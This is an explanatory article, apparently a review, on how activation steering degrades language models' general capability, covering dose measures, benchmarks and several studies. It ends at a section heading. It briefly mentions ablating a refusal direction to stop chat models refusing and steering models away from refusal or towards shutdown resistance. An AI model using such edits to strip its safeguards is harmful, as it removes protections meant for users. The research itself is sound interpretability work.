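# Why stronger activation interventions degrade a language model's general capability

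## What is an activation intervention, and how is its strength measured?

An activation intervention is a deliberate change to a language model's internal state while it runs. Most interventions leave the model's weights unchanged and alter the intermediate numbers it computes from the text so far to choose the next word. Researchers use this technique, usually called activation steering, to make a model refuse more or fewer requests, agree less readily with its user, stay on a topic or write more cheerfully. Preparing an intervention can be faster than retraining. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) prepared one in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, while retraining the same model for the same behaviour took ten minutes on two. But past some strength, an intervention causes the model to start losing fluency,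 knowledge and reasoning ability. Quantifying that loss requires measuring both the intervention's strength and the model's ability, which are each harder to measure than they seem.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length $d$. In GPT-2 XL, an early test bed for steering, $d$ is 1,600; in Llama 2 7B it is 4,096. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 2 7B). Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes something and adds it on:

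$$h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{Attn}(\mathrm{Norm}(h)), \qquad h \leftarrow h + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$$

This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is an activation, written $h$. Since each layer only adds to the stream, a vector that a researcher adds at layer 13 also reaches every later layer.

"Norm" stands for a normalisation layer, which rescales the activation to a standard size before a block reads it. Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 all use a version called RMSNorm, which Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, write as

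$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \frac{h}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)} \odot g, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(h) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} h_i^2}$$

where $g$ is a learned list of scale factors, one per coordinate, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. If an activation doubles in length and keeps its direction, the next block receives exactly the same input as before. What does get through is the proportion between the parts of the activation. Suppose someone adds a vector as long as the activation and at right angles to it. The sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times longer than the original, the normalisation layer shrinks it back, and everything that was there before now reaches the block at about 71% of its former size.

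The model turns the last layer's activation into one score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts each token $z$'s score $a_z$ into a probability, $p_z = e^{a_z} / \sum_{z'} e^{a_{z'}}$, and the model draws the next token from this distribution.

### Features as directions

Steering assumes that properties of the text, or of the model's own state, correspond to directions in the space of activations. Such a property is called a feature, and the dot product of an activation with the feature's direction measures how strongly the feature is present. This hypothesis is fairly well supported. For example, Panickssery and colleagues compared a refusal direction in Llama 2 with the activations at each word of an answer. The similarity was positive where the model declined to help and negative where the answer named the forbidden act, which was breaking into a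 friend's Instagram account.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at exact right angles to one another but vastly more at *almost* right angles, and models seem to use these extra directions to represent more features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) looked for features in the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet using sparse autoencoders, small networks that approximate each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The three dictionaries held about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were inactive throughout a sample of ten million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so still far outnumber the model's dimensions, which for a model of this kind number in the thousands. The dictionaries were also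 incomplete, since their reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations but not all of it. Because there are so many more features than dimensions, most features overlap slightly with many others, which is called feature entanglement.

### The main kinds of intervention

Adding vectors to change meaning is older than large language models. The word2vec embeddings of 2013 already allowed a kind of arithmetic on words, and in 2022 Subramani and colleagues found vectors that made a frozen language model produce chosen sentences, at the cost of a fresh gradient-descent search for each one. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, got rid of the search. They ran the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added the difference back in while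 the model worked on a new prompt:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ the steering strength. A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, so Panickssery and colleagues averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair was one multiple-choice question with two different answer letters attached, one letter matching the behaviour and the other its opposite. Their vector is a difference of means,

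$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

and they added it at every token after the user's prompt. They called the method Contrastive Activation Addition, or CAA. The version published at a conference in 2024 lists the first author as Nina Rimsky, and later papers mostly cite it under that name. It has become the standard baseline.

**Directional ablation** removes a feature instead of adding one. With $r$ a direction of length 1,

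$$h' = h - (r \cdot h)\,r$$

Arditi and colleagues used directional ablation in 2024 to stop chat models from refusing requests. The method removes an activation's entire component along a feature's direction, so the activation determines the amount removed and there is no $\alpha$ to choose. The plain version therefore cannot remove only part of a feature.

**Clamping** holds a feature at a fixed value. If the sparse autoencoder reads the feature at strength $f(h)$ and its direction is $u$, then setting it to $c$ means

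$$h' = h + (c - f(h))\,u$$

so a token on which the feature is already strong gets a smaller push than one on which it is absent. Templeton and colleagues applied clamping to Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024, and turning up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model talk about the bridge. In a follow-up, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes the operation more simply, as adding a constant along the feature's direction, with a "steering factor" that ran from −20 to 20.

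**Rotation** turns the activation towards a direction $s$ and keeps its length. If $w$ is the unit vector along the part of $h$ at right angles to $s$, then

$$h' = \|h\|\left(\gamma s + \sqrt{1-\gamma^2}\,w\right)$$

where $\gamma$, between −1 and 1, is the cosine of the angle that the new activation should make with $s$. Vu and Nguyen use a more restricted rotation that happens inside one fixed plane and leaves the other $d-2$ dimensions untouched.

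**Learned edits** use an optimiser to choose how the activations change. A simple form is $h' = Ah + b$, with the matrix $A$ and the vector $b$ fitted to data. Other methods train the model's weights until it produces the altered activations without further intervention. The usual name for this group of methods is representation editing. Some of them have an adjustable strength, but it is often a weight that blends the original activation with the edited one, and there is no obvious way to convert that weight to $\alpha$.

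### Why α alone says little

Turner and colleagues say their coefficient is typically below 15, while Panickssery and colleagues mostly used 1 and −1. These numbers can't be compared directly, because $\alpha$ multiplies a vector whose length depends on the prompts, the layer and the model. Authors also measure $\alpha$ in different units. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) steers a model that handles both images and text, at layers where activations have an average length of about 244 to 391 and the steering vectors a length of 33 to 59. At those layers, a strength of 1 moves the activation by about 14% of its length if the unit is the steering vector, but by 100%, roughly seven times as far, if the unit is the activation's length.

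Activations also differ in length across layers and models. Heimersheim and Turner (2023) found in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass* that activation length grows by about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL, or roughly eightfold over its 48 layers. The growth is less smooth in other models. Dang and Ngo (2026) observed in *Selective Steering* that activation length in Qwen2.5-7B rises quickly in the early layers, stays stable in the middle and climbs steeply near the output. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports that larger models also tend to have longer activations, so it expresses every strength as a fraction of activation length.

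That fraction is the relative dose:

$$\eta = \frac{|\alpha|\,\|v\|}{\|h\|}$$

The bars denote length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) defines $\eta$ this way, with the average length of unsteered activations at the layer in the denominator. If a steering vector has length 10 and $\alpha = 4$, the added vector has length 40. At a late layer where activations have length 400, $\eta$ is 0.1, a small change. At an early layer where they have length 50, $\eta$ is 0.8, and the added vector is nearly as long as the activation itself. A researcher who compares layers at constant $\alpha$ is therefore also varying $\eta$, which Panickssery and colleagues list as a limitation of their own search for the best layer.

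A single typical length is a reasonable denominator only if activations at one layer have similar lengths, which they mostly do. In Llama 3.1 8B, *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 2% to 8% of the mean from the fourth layer onwards, measured at the last token of each text. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, found similar figures for Llama and Qwen models at the last prompt token, but 53% for Gemma 2 9B, whose normalisation layers sit in different places. When all prompt tokens are pooled, the standard deviation reaches 140% of the mean in Llama 3.1 8B and 479% in Qwen2.5 7B, largely because the first token can have an enormous activation. This inflates the mean, so an $\eta$ computed from it would be far too low for ordinary tokens. *Contrastive Covariance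 Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) avoids this problem by scaling the push to each token's own activation, and tests fractions from 0 to 1.

Interventions that are equally strong relative to the length of the activations can still have different effects at different layers. In *Look Before You Steer* (2026), activations in a two-billion-parameter model had a length of about 75 at layer 22 and about 188 at layer 24. The experimenters scaled their coefficients by that length, so the intervention at layer 24 was 2.5 times larger in absolute terms, and it made the text incoherent. The paper attributes this to the larger absolute size. But the two interventions seem to have been the same size relative to the activations, which suggests that something else about a layer so near the output contributed. Measuring strength relative to activation length accounts for one difference between layers,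 but the effects of other differences have to be found by experiment.

### Measuring strength by angle

Because normalisation layers discard length, one can also ask how far an intervention *turns* the activation. Aparin and Gaintseva measure this with the cosine of the angle between activation and steering direction. It is 0 at right angles and 1 when the two coincide. If an activation of length $\|h\|$ starts at cosine $c$, and the steering direction has length 1, then reaching a target cosine $\gamma$ by plain addition takes

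$$\alpha = \|h\|\left(\frac{\gamma\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}} - c\right)$$

To reach a target cosine of 0.7, a token whose activation starts at cosine 0.2 needs a push of 0.76 times the activation's length, and one that starts at −0.2 needs 1.16 times. A fixed $\alpha$ therefore leaves different tokens at different angles, even when their activations are equally long. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the denominator approaches zero and the required $\alpha$ grows without limit, because no finite addition can completely remove the original content.

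When the steering vector starts at right angles to the activation, dose and angle convert simply:

| Relative dose η | Angle turned | Cosine reached | New length ÷ old length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 11° | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 0.45 | 1.12 |
| 0.8 | 39° | 0.62 | 1.28 |
| 1.0 | 45° | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 2.0 | 63° | 0.89 | 2.24 |

At small doses, the relative dose and the cosine are nearly equal. They diverge above about 0.5, where addition also starts to lengthen the activation noticeably. Whether that lengthening does harm is a separate question. Ablation can be measured on the same scale, because the component it removes, as a fraction of the activation's length, equals the absolute value of the activation's original cosine.

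Vu and Nguyen steer activations to positions from 0° to 360° on a circle in a fixed plane. Only the part of the activation inside that plane rotates, so if that part is small, even half a turn is a small move in the full space.

### Measuring capability

The oldest yardstick is how well the model predicts real text. For $n$ tokens $z_1, \dots, z_n$, the cross-entropy is the average surprise,

$$\mathrm{CE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(z_i \mid \text{text before } z_i)$$

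and perplexity is $e^{\mathrm{CE}}$. Lower is better for both, and a rise of 0.1 in cross-entropy means a perplexity about 10% higher. Raj scores 32,768 tokens of Wikipedia text per model this way, which makes the measure sensitive to small damage. The choice of text matters, however. When Turner and colleagues steered GPT-2 XL towards weddings, its perplexity *fell* on sentences about weddings and held steady on the rest, so a test text close to the target behaviour can hide a loss. Models also cut text into tokens differently, and only changes within one model are comparable. A deeper limitation is that the model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

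Some papers use "perplexity" for a different measurement, in which an unsteered model scores text written by the steered model. Turner and colleagues measure fluency this way, with a GPT-3 model as the scorer. This method detects word salad, but it gives good scores to any predictable text, including a single phrase repeated over and over. Scores also depend on the text's content, not just on how well it is written. Vu and Nguyen found that harmful answers scored better than refusals.

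MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, is the most common test of knowledge. It is quick to run, and its scores are easy to interpret if the reader checks the format. Panickssery and colleagues cut the questions from four options to two and reported the average probability of the right letter, which was 0.63 without steering. Guessing gives 0.5, so a model reduced to guessing would lose only 0.13. A larger limitation is that a model can pass a multiple-choice test without writing a sentence. Raj selected interventions that lowered scores by at most three percentage points on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests, then asked the steered models for free-form answers. Of 288 matched sets of three answers, 12 contained at least one that had not ended after 4,096 tokens.

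GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems that need several steps of written arithmetic, and one slip can spoil the answer. The strict scoring rule accepts an answer only in a set format, while the flexible rule takes the last number in the text. Strict scores can mislead, because a model can lose the point for a correct answer in the wrong format. Vu and Nguyen found that this often happened with a steered 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. Long answers are also slow to generate, which keeps samples small. Raj used 64 problems, so each is worth 1.6 percentage points, and for 42 of the 56 interventions he could not distinguish the change in score from zero.

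For open-ended writing, researchers use judges, usually another language model. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how much of the target behaviour each answer showed, from 1 to 10. They warn that such scores change with the wording of the instructions, and they checked a sample by hand. Raj used a newer judge but did not compare its scores with human ones. Researchers sometimes measure relevance automatically. Turner and colleagues, for example, compare an embedding of the prompt with an embedding of the continuation, which would presumably give a high score to a continuation that repeats the prompt. A judge that scores only the target behaviour, or only fluency, can give a high score to an answer with factual or arithmetic errors.

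## How much capability is lost as steering gets stronger?

Adding a vector to a model's activations causes no measurable loss of capability at low strength, but at high strength it leaves the model completely unable to answer questions. The loss that matters in practice is how much capability is gone by the time the model's behaviour changes enough to be useful. Four studies published between January 2025 and November 2026 estimate this loss at between a few points of accuracy and about twenty. The estimates probably differ because the experimenters used different steering strengths and tested different abilities.

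### From no damage to total failure

In *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured capability loss up to the point of collapse in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Their method, FGAA, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the few features that best separate wanted from unwanted text, then builds a steering vector meant to raise those features. They compared it with a CAA vector, the direction of a single autoencoder feature, and a vector optimised to raise one feature while disturbing the others as little as possible. They normalised every vector to length 1, multiplied it by the steering scale and added it at layer 12, so a scale of 40 means an added vector of length 40. These scales apply only to this layer of this model.

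Perplexity on 100 web documents, averaged over nine steering goals, stayed close to normal up to a scale of about 40, then rose more steeply for all four methods. Below that scale, only the single-feature vectors raised it noticeably. Accuracy on MMLU and its harder ten-option successor, MMLU-Pro, held until a scale of about 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and ended near zero. Random guessing would still score about 25% on MMLU and 10% on MMLU-Pro, so the model had probably stopped producing valid answers.

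The position of the bend is approximate because Soo and colleagues ran the benchmarks with only five questions from each MMLU subject, ten from each MMLU-Pro category and three of the nine steering goals. The overall shape is clearer. The curve starts flat and then falls steeply, roughly as it would if the loss grew with the square of the strength.

The steering strength that scores best on short, open-ended text can be high enough that the model has already lost a good deal of its knowledge, or at least its ability to use it. Soo and colleagues chose the best strength for each goal by having GPT-4o-mini rate 33-token completions for target behaviour and for coherence, then multiplying the two scores. For a vector that makes Gemma-2-2B write about love, the best scale was 80. That is twice the scale at which the perplexity curve starts to bend upward, and well inside the range where MMLU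 accuracy was falling for the three goals they tested on it.

### What a default setting costs

In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Auto Steer, a commercial steering tool from the interpretability company Goodfire, at the strength Goodfire recommends. The tool takes a plain-language request, such as being funny or concise, and generates examples with and without the behaviour. It then picks out the autoencoder features that separate the two sets and returns a short list of features with new values. The researchers applied 14 such requests to Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models answered 171 MMLU questions, three per subject, writing out their reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o-mini scored the written reasoning for target behaviour and coherence, with 5 as the best score.

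| | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.78 | 4.57 | 64% | 3.09 | 4.94 | 86% |
| Prompting | 2.98 | 4.62 | 66% | 3.11 | 4.94 | 87% |
| Auto Steer | 3.34 | 2.24 | 46% | 3.57 | 3.89 | 73% |
| Both together | 3.86 | 2.52 | 53% | 3.33 | 4.41 | 79% |

Accuracy with Auto Steer was 20 points lower than with prompting on the smaller model and 13.5 points lower on the larger one. Prompting appears not to reduce accuracy here, but it also barely changed behaviour, raising the behaviour score on Llama 70B by only 0.02. The comparison is therefore between a strong intervention and a very weak one.

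The results for both methods together are more informative. On Llama 8B, the combination produced more of the target behaviour than Auto Steer alone, and yet accuracy was almost seven points higher. If being funny or emotional were itself what spoiled the answers, the combination should have done worse. This supports Sprejer and colleagues' view that the damage comes mainly from the way Auto Steer changes activations and only to a lesser degree from the behaviours people ask for. (On Llama 70B, the combination was both weaker and less harmful than Auto Steer alone, so it doesn't help to decide the matter.)

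Accuracy also varied widely around the average, depending on the style requested. Academic questions already draw out concise and diplomatic answers, and steering Llama 8B towards either style left accuracy at 60.8%. Steering towards humour lowered it to 32.2%, towards emotion to 33.3%, and towards an educational tone to 24.7%, which is what guessing would give. On Llama 70B, accuracy was lowest with a motivational tone, at 36.3%.

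Some of this loss probably comes from missing answer tags rather than lost knowledge. Sprejer and colleagues asked for the final choice inside a marked tag and counted any response without the tag as wrong, and incoherent responses tended to lack it. They also tested only one strength. They point out that this default may have been too high and may have affected the 8B model more than the 70B one, so the gap between the two doesn't show that larger models lose less capability under steering.

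Other evidence on size is mixed. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B withstood pushes in arbitrary directions better than smaller models did. But the best-performing method in the next study did about as much damage at 9 billion parameters as at 2 billion. The four main studies used only open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, and most of the models have fewer than 10 billion. Anthropic's 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet, which also found that coherence suffers at extreme settings, are a rare exception. It is unknown how the numbers carry over to the much more capable models of late 2026.

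### Comparing many methods with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, varied the strength and tested far more methods. Their evaluation suite, SteerScope, covers 23 methods on the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2: 19 kinds of activation steering, two kinds of prompting and two of fine-tuning. The target was always to bring a given concept into the model's answers, with up to 500 different concepts. The suite has 15 metrics. One measures how clearly the concept appears, and three concern transfer to other languages and dependence on training data. The remaining eleven measure side effects on fluency, relevance, knowledge, language understanding, mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness, social bias (two metrics) and the handling of harmful and harmless requests (another two). The side effects go into one composite score,

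$$S(\alpha) = \frac{1}{11}\sum_{j=1}^{11}\frac{\text{worsening on metric } j \text{ at strength } \alpha}{\text{range of metric } j}$$

so a composite of 0.10 means that the metrics worsened by ten percentage points of their range on average.

As strength increased, the concept and the side effects generally increased together. At both model sizes, any activation method that got more of the concept into the answers than prompting also had a larger composite. A-PSR, which learns both a direction and a rule for how strongly to steer at each token, was the strongest. At its selected strength, it raised the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 2, by 1.20 points on the 2B model with a composite of 0.11, and by 1.30 points on the 9B model with a composite of 0.12.

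Weighting eleven unlike metrics equally is arbitrary, so Yang and colleagues redrew the weights at random a million times. In more than 99.8% of the draws, no method beat prompting on both counts. When they drew weights that concentrated on a few metrics, the figure fell to 89% for the 2B model and 92% for the 9B model. The result therefore doesn't depend much on the weights, but it may depend on the task. A prompt can ask the model to mention a concept in one sentence, whereas steering might do better with a property that is hard to put into words.

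Their scores for English prompts, which GPT-4o-mini gave on scales from 0 to 2, show the trade-off more concretely. Each pair of numbers gives the change for the 2B model first and the 9B model second, at the steering strength that best balanced concept, relevance and fluency.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored prompt | 0.96 / 1.08 | 0.11 / 0.04 | 0.01 / 0.04 |
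| Fixed, blunt prompt | 0.77 / 1.45 | 0.30 / 0.51 | 0.02 / −0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.41 | 0.48 / 0.20 | 0.07 / 0.10 |
| HyperSteer (a network writes the vector) | 0.79 / 1.25 | 0.34 / 0.44 | 0.16 / 0.09 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 / 0.46 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.26 / 0.14 |

Steering with the difference of means, which is essentially the CAA recipe, lowers the relevance score by nearly as much as it raises the concept score. But the blunt prompt, an instruction to include the concept even if it makes no sense, also lowers relevance substantially, without reducing fluency. Some of the lost relevance therefore comes from the task itself, so lost fluency is a clearer sign of damage. The prompts score better on fluency than every activation method in the table, except that HyperSteer and A-PSR nearly tie with them on the larger model.

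The same strength can also do more harm on other inputs. Yang and colleagues kept the strengths they had chosen and switched to Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish prompts. On the 2B model, the difference of means added as much of the concept as before, but the loss of relevance rose from 0.27 to 0.61 and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. Of the 13 methods with a sizeable effect in English, 11 lost more relevance in the other languages. A developer who calibrates a vector on English text could easily miss this extra harm.

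### Small gains at low strength

Weak steering sometimes improves benchmark scores for no obvious reason. In Soo and colleagues' tests, MMLU-Pro accuracy rose slightly at low steering scales for every method except FGAA. They suggest that weak steering may act like helpful noise, since adding noise during fine-tuning can improve a model. The rise could also be luck, because the test had only around 140 questions, each worth 0.7 percentage points.

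Yang and colleagues also saw gains at weak strengths, and tested their cause by reversing the vectors. The gains disappeared or turned into losses, whereas the reversed vectors should have helped just as much if any small disturbance helped. The concept itself therefore seems to interact with the ability the benchmark measures, which is evidence for feature entanglement and against the noise idea. They ran this check only for MMLU on the 2B model.

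Gains are less surprising when the vector is meant to help, but even a helpful vector becomes harmful if it is applied too strongly. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) describes a steering method meant to improve reasoning in Llama-3.2-1B. Accuracy on GSM8K and on a set of commonsense questions rose as the strength increased from 0, then began to fall at 0.5.

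### Steering within a capability budget

Raj asked how strongly one can steer a model without losing more than a set number of points of accuracy. He built CAA vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal, hallucination and resistance to shutdown, in four chat models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B). For each behaviour, he chose the layer where the vector changed the behaviour most, without considering capability. At that layer, he tried strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and measured the change in accuracy on three multiple-choice tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of a text).

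A strength $\alpha$ was acceptable under a budget $\varepsilon$ if

$$\min_k \; \mathrm{LCB}_{95}\!\left[\Delta A_k(\alpha)\right] \ge -\varepsilon$$

where $\Delta A_k$ is the change in accuracy on test $k$ and $\mathrm{LCB}_{95}$ is the lower end of its 95% confidence interval. So even the pessimistic estimate for the worst of the three tests had to stay within the budget. Among the acceptable strengths, Raj picked the one that moved the behaviour most, with zero allowed if nothing else qualified. He then froze the setting and checked it on new questions. A setting survived if the behaviour still moved in the intended direction and all three tests still passed the same bound.

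Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions make 56 cases. When the allowed capability loss was one percentage point, 32 cases ended up with no steering at all. Of the other 24, the effect on behaviour held up on new data in 23, but only 9 (37.5%) also stayed within the capability limit. With a limit of three points, 55 cases had some steering and 40 of them (72.7%) met both conditions on new data. With a limit of five points, all 56 had some steering and 43 (76.8%) met both. The effect on behaviour was much more stable than the capability loss. The average shift in the probability of the target answer was 0.125 on the data used for selection and 0.124 on new data.

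The 37.5% rate makes the loss look worse than it is. Each test had between 1,172 and 1,500 questions, so the confidence intervals are wide compared with the one-point budget. Suppose an intervention does no net harm but flips 5% of the answers, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. With 1,500 questions, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.05/1500}$, or about 0.6 points, and the lower end of the interval is about 1.1 points below zero. This harmless intervention would normally fail the one-point budget. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget is sensitive to sample size. The procedure also tends to select settings close to the limit, and some of those will cross it on fresh questions by chance. The rate for a three-point budget is a better guide, and even there more than a quarter of the settings failed.

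Raj then checked whether the vectors had earned their effect, or whether any disturbance of the same size would have done as well. At each of the 109 distinct nonzero settings he substituted three kinds of vector, with 20 samples of each:

- random directions of the same length;
- vectors built from the same examples with the labels shuffled;
- random directions rescaled until they changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated prompts as much as the real vector did.

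The real vectors moved behaviour by 0.124 on average, while the average for each kind of substitute was below 0.004. The rescaled random directions are the strictest comparison because they disrupt unrelated text equally but barely change the target behaviour. This suggests that some of the disruption a learned vector causes does contribute to control. But Raj measured only the target behaviour in these controls, so they don't show whether random directions also damage capability less, which matters for any explanation of the loss.

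Steering one behaviour might also change others. To see how well the similarity between vectors predicts this, Raj steered one behaviour and measured another, for all 42 ordered pairs, at seven depths in each model, with the relative dose $\eta$ fixed at 0.2. If two vectors pointed in similar directions, steering with one tended to move the other behaviour the same way, but the link was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.29. The *size* of the spillover was almost unrelated to how closely the vectors aligned (0.04). It depended more on depth, averaging 0.036 at 42% of the way through the model and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the other depths. Of the 21 vectors for the two Llama models and Mistral, 15 also worked best at the 42% depth. Steering may therefore spill over most at the layers where it is most effective.

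### Which abilities go first

Raj also tested his settings for the three-point budget on two abilities that the budget did not cover. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63% on average, and accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points.

Steering very probably does reduce capability, but the average loss of ten points is less precise than 56 measurements would suggest, because all of them use the same 64 problems and the same four models. Only 14 of the 56 cases showed a clear decrease on their own, but if steering did no harm, just one or two would have done so by chance. A real loss of ten points would often go unnoticed in a single case, because with 64 problems, a setting that flips a quarter of the answers has an interval of roughly ±12 points.

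It is also somewhat unfair to compare a ten-point loss on GSM8K with a three-point loss on multiple-choice tests, since Raj selected the settings for small multiple-choice losses. Written arithmetic still seems more fragile, because this selection can't fully explain the difference. On new multiple-choice questions, 44 of the 55 nonzero settings also stayed within the three-point bound.

One reason for the gap is that errors compound. A multiple-choice question requires a single decision, while a word problem requires several correct steps in a row, and Raj's vector acts on every token of the answer. If steering adds a 2% chance of error at each step, a one-step question loses about 2%, while a five-step problem loses $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10%. The real mechanism is surely more complicated, since models sometimes correct their own mistakes, but a gap of this size doesn't require any special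 weakness in arithmetic.

Tool use shows a similar pattern. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could decide whether to call a tool, ask for missing information or decline, and then carry the task through. On Qwen3-8B, one steering method did slightly better than prompting on the initial decision (42.0% against 40.5%) but much worse on the follow-up (16.25% against 24.5%). *ChainSearch* (2026) varied how often the model was steered, using an artificial arithmetic task and vectors meant to make reasoning more correct. Steering before every arithmetic step, or at several kinds of position, changed more of the 512 outcomes than steering once before the first step, and most of the additional changes were for the worse.

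As steering gets stronger, accuracy does not obviously fall sooner on harder questions. MMLU-Pro demands more reasoning than MMLU, but in Soo and colleagues' tests, scores on both fell over the same range of steering scales. SteerScope includes only the easiest level of problems in its mathematics test, so its composite score may understate how much steering harms longer solutions.

Perplexity is usually the first measure to change, and it tracks steering strength most closely. In Raj's data, the increase in cross-entropy had a rank correlation of 0.82 with $\eta$, compared with 0.57 for the drop in GSM8K performance. But he scored far more text than word problems, so perplexity may change first because it is measured more precisely, rather than because text prediction degrades before arithmetic.

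Which abilities suffer most can also depend on the direction of the intervention. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Maraia, Valentino and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for making models judge whether an argument is valid regardless of whether its conclusion is believable. A small network is trained to predict what the activation would be if letters replaced the content words, as in "All X need Y", and that prediction is blended into the real activation. On a multilingual version of MMLU, scores then fell more in factual subjects such as geography and biology than in formal logic and abstract algebra, as one would expect from a method designed to suppress content. The general loss was modest at the blends that worked best, roughly 40% to 60%, where perplexity rose by at most 5%. At blends of 80% or more, it rose by more than 10%.

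Two tests from 2026 found large improvements from steering models trained to reason at length before answering, even though these models would seem to have the most capability to lose because their answers contain so many steps. *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters away from rechecking its work raised accuracy on 500 competition problems from 60.8% to 78.4% and shortened the average answer from 1,547 words to 1,008. Answers could not exceed 4,096 tokens, so part of the gain may come from solutions that now finished within the limit. Prompting the model to reflect less reached only 67.2%.

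The other test, in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026), used a vector that triggers step-by-step reasoning in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. When the model had to answer directly, the vector raised GSM8K accuracy from 36.8% to 74.8%. Ordinary step-by-step prompting gave 77.4%, so the vector switched on an ability the model already had rather than improving it. In both tests, the experimenters steered the reasoning process in a direction they had chosen because it helps. The results are therefore less direct evidence of how a vector for sycophancy or cheerfulness affects a long chain of reasoning than Raj's word problems, which were tested on ordinary chat models.

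### What failing text looks like

Mild damage is easy to overlook. The completions that Soo and colleagues print at the strength they judged best are mostly grammatical. In the 9B version of Gemma 2, a vector for conspiracy theories at scale 120 produces confident sentences about aliens and the Vatican, with capital letters in odd places, such as "there are many planets out There in our Universe". These completions are too short to show whether the text would have stayed coherent for a page. Soo and colleagues describe all output from the 2B model above a scale of 150 as absurdly incoherent.

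Steering can also produce text that is on topic but incoherent. About half of the responses from Llama 8B under Auto Steer scored 2 or lower for coherence. On Sprejer and colleagues' scale, a 2 means that some relevant ideas are recognizable, but the wording breaks down and the response has no proper structure. A 1 means that the response repeats the prompt, goes off task or consists of random words. Coherence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.30). Responses with a coherence near 1 still contained the right answer 30% to 35% of the time, a little above chance, compared with 70% to 90% for those with a 5.

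Damage can also be mistaken for a change in behaviour. When Raj steered towards hallucination, a judge model's average score for made-up content rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale from 0 to 4. It also rose to about 2.08 when he steered away from hallucination. A vector that increases an error in both directions is probably just making the model less accurate. In another example, which Raj chose for its contrast, Llama 3.1 was steered away from refusing a question about avoiding taxes. It first declined to give information and then listed several tax tips.

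In Raj's tests, only Llama 3.1 gave answers that never ended. This happened in 7 of 24 answers when he steered away from refusal and 5 of 24 when he steered towards hallucination. Leaving out such failures can make published curves look better than they should. Raj removed the unfinished answers, along with their counterparts under the other settings, before the judge scored anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, which steered models towards answering yes or no, dropped every strength at which fewer than 20 responses contained a readable answer, so most of its curves stop early.

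## Why does the damage start slowly and then grow fast?

A well-trained language model already predicts text about as well as it can, so a small push on its activations in any direction barely worsens its predictions. The target behaviour is not at such an optimum, and it usually responds straight away. In two theories that formalize this idea, the loss of capability at first grows with the square of the steering strength, while the target behaviour grows roughly in proportion to it, so doubling a weak push roughly doubles the effect and quadruples the loss.

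### Why a small push costs almost nothing

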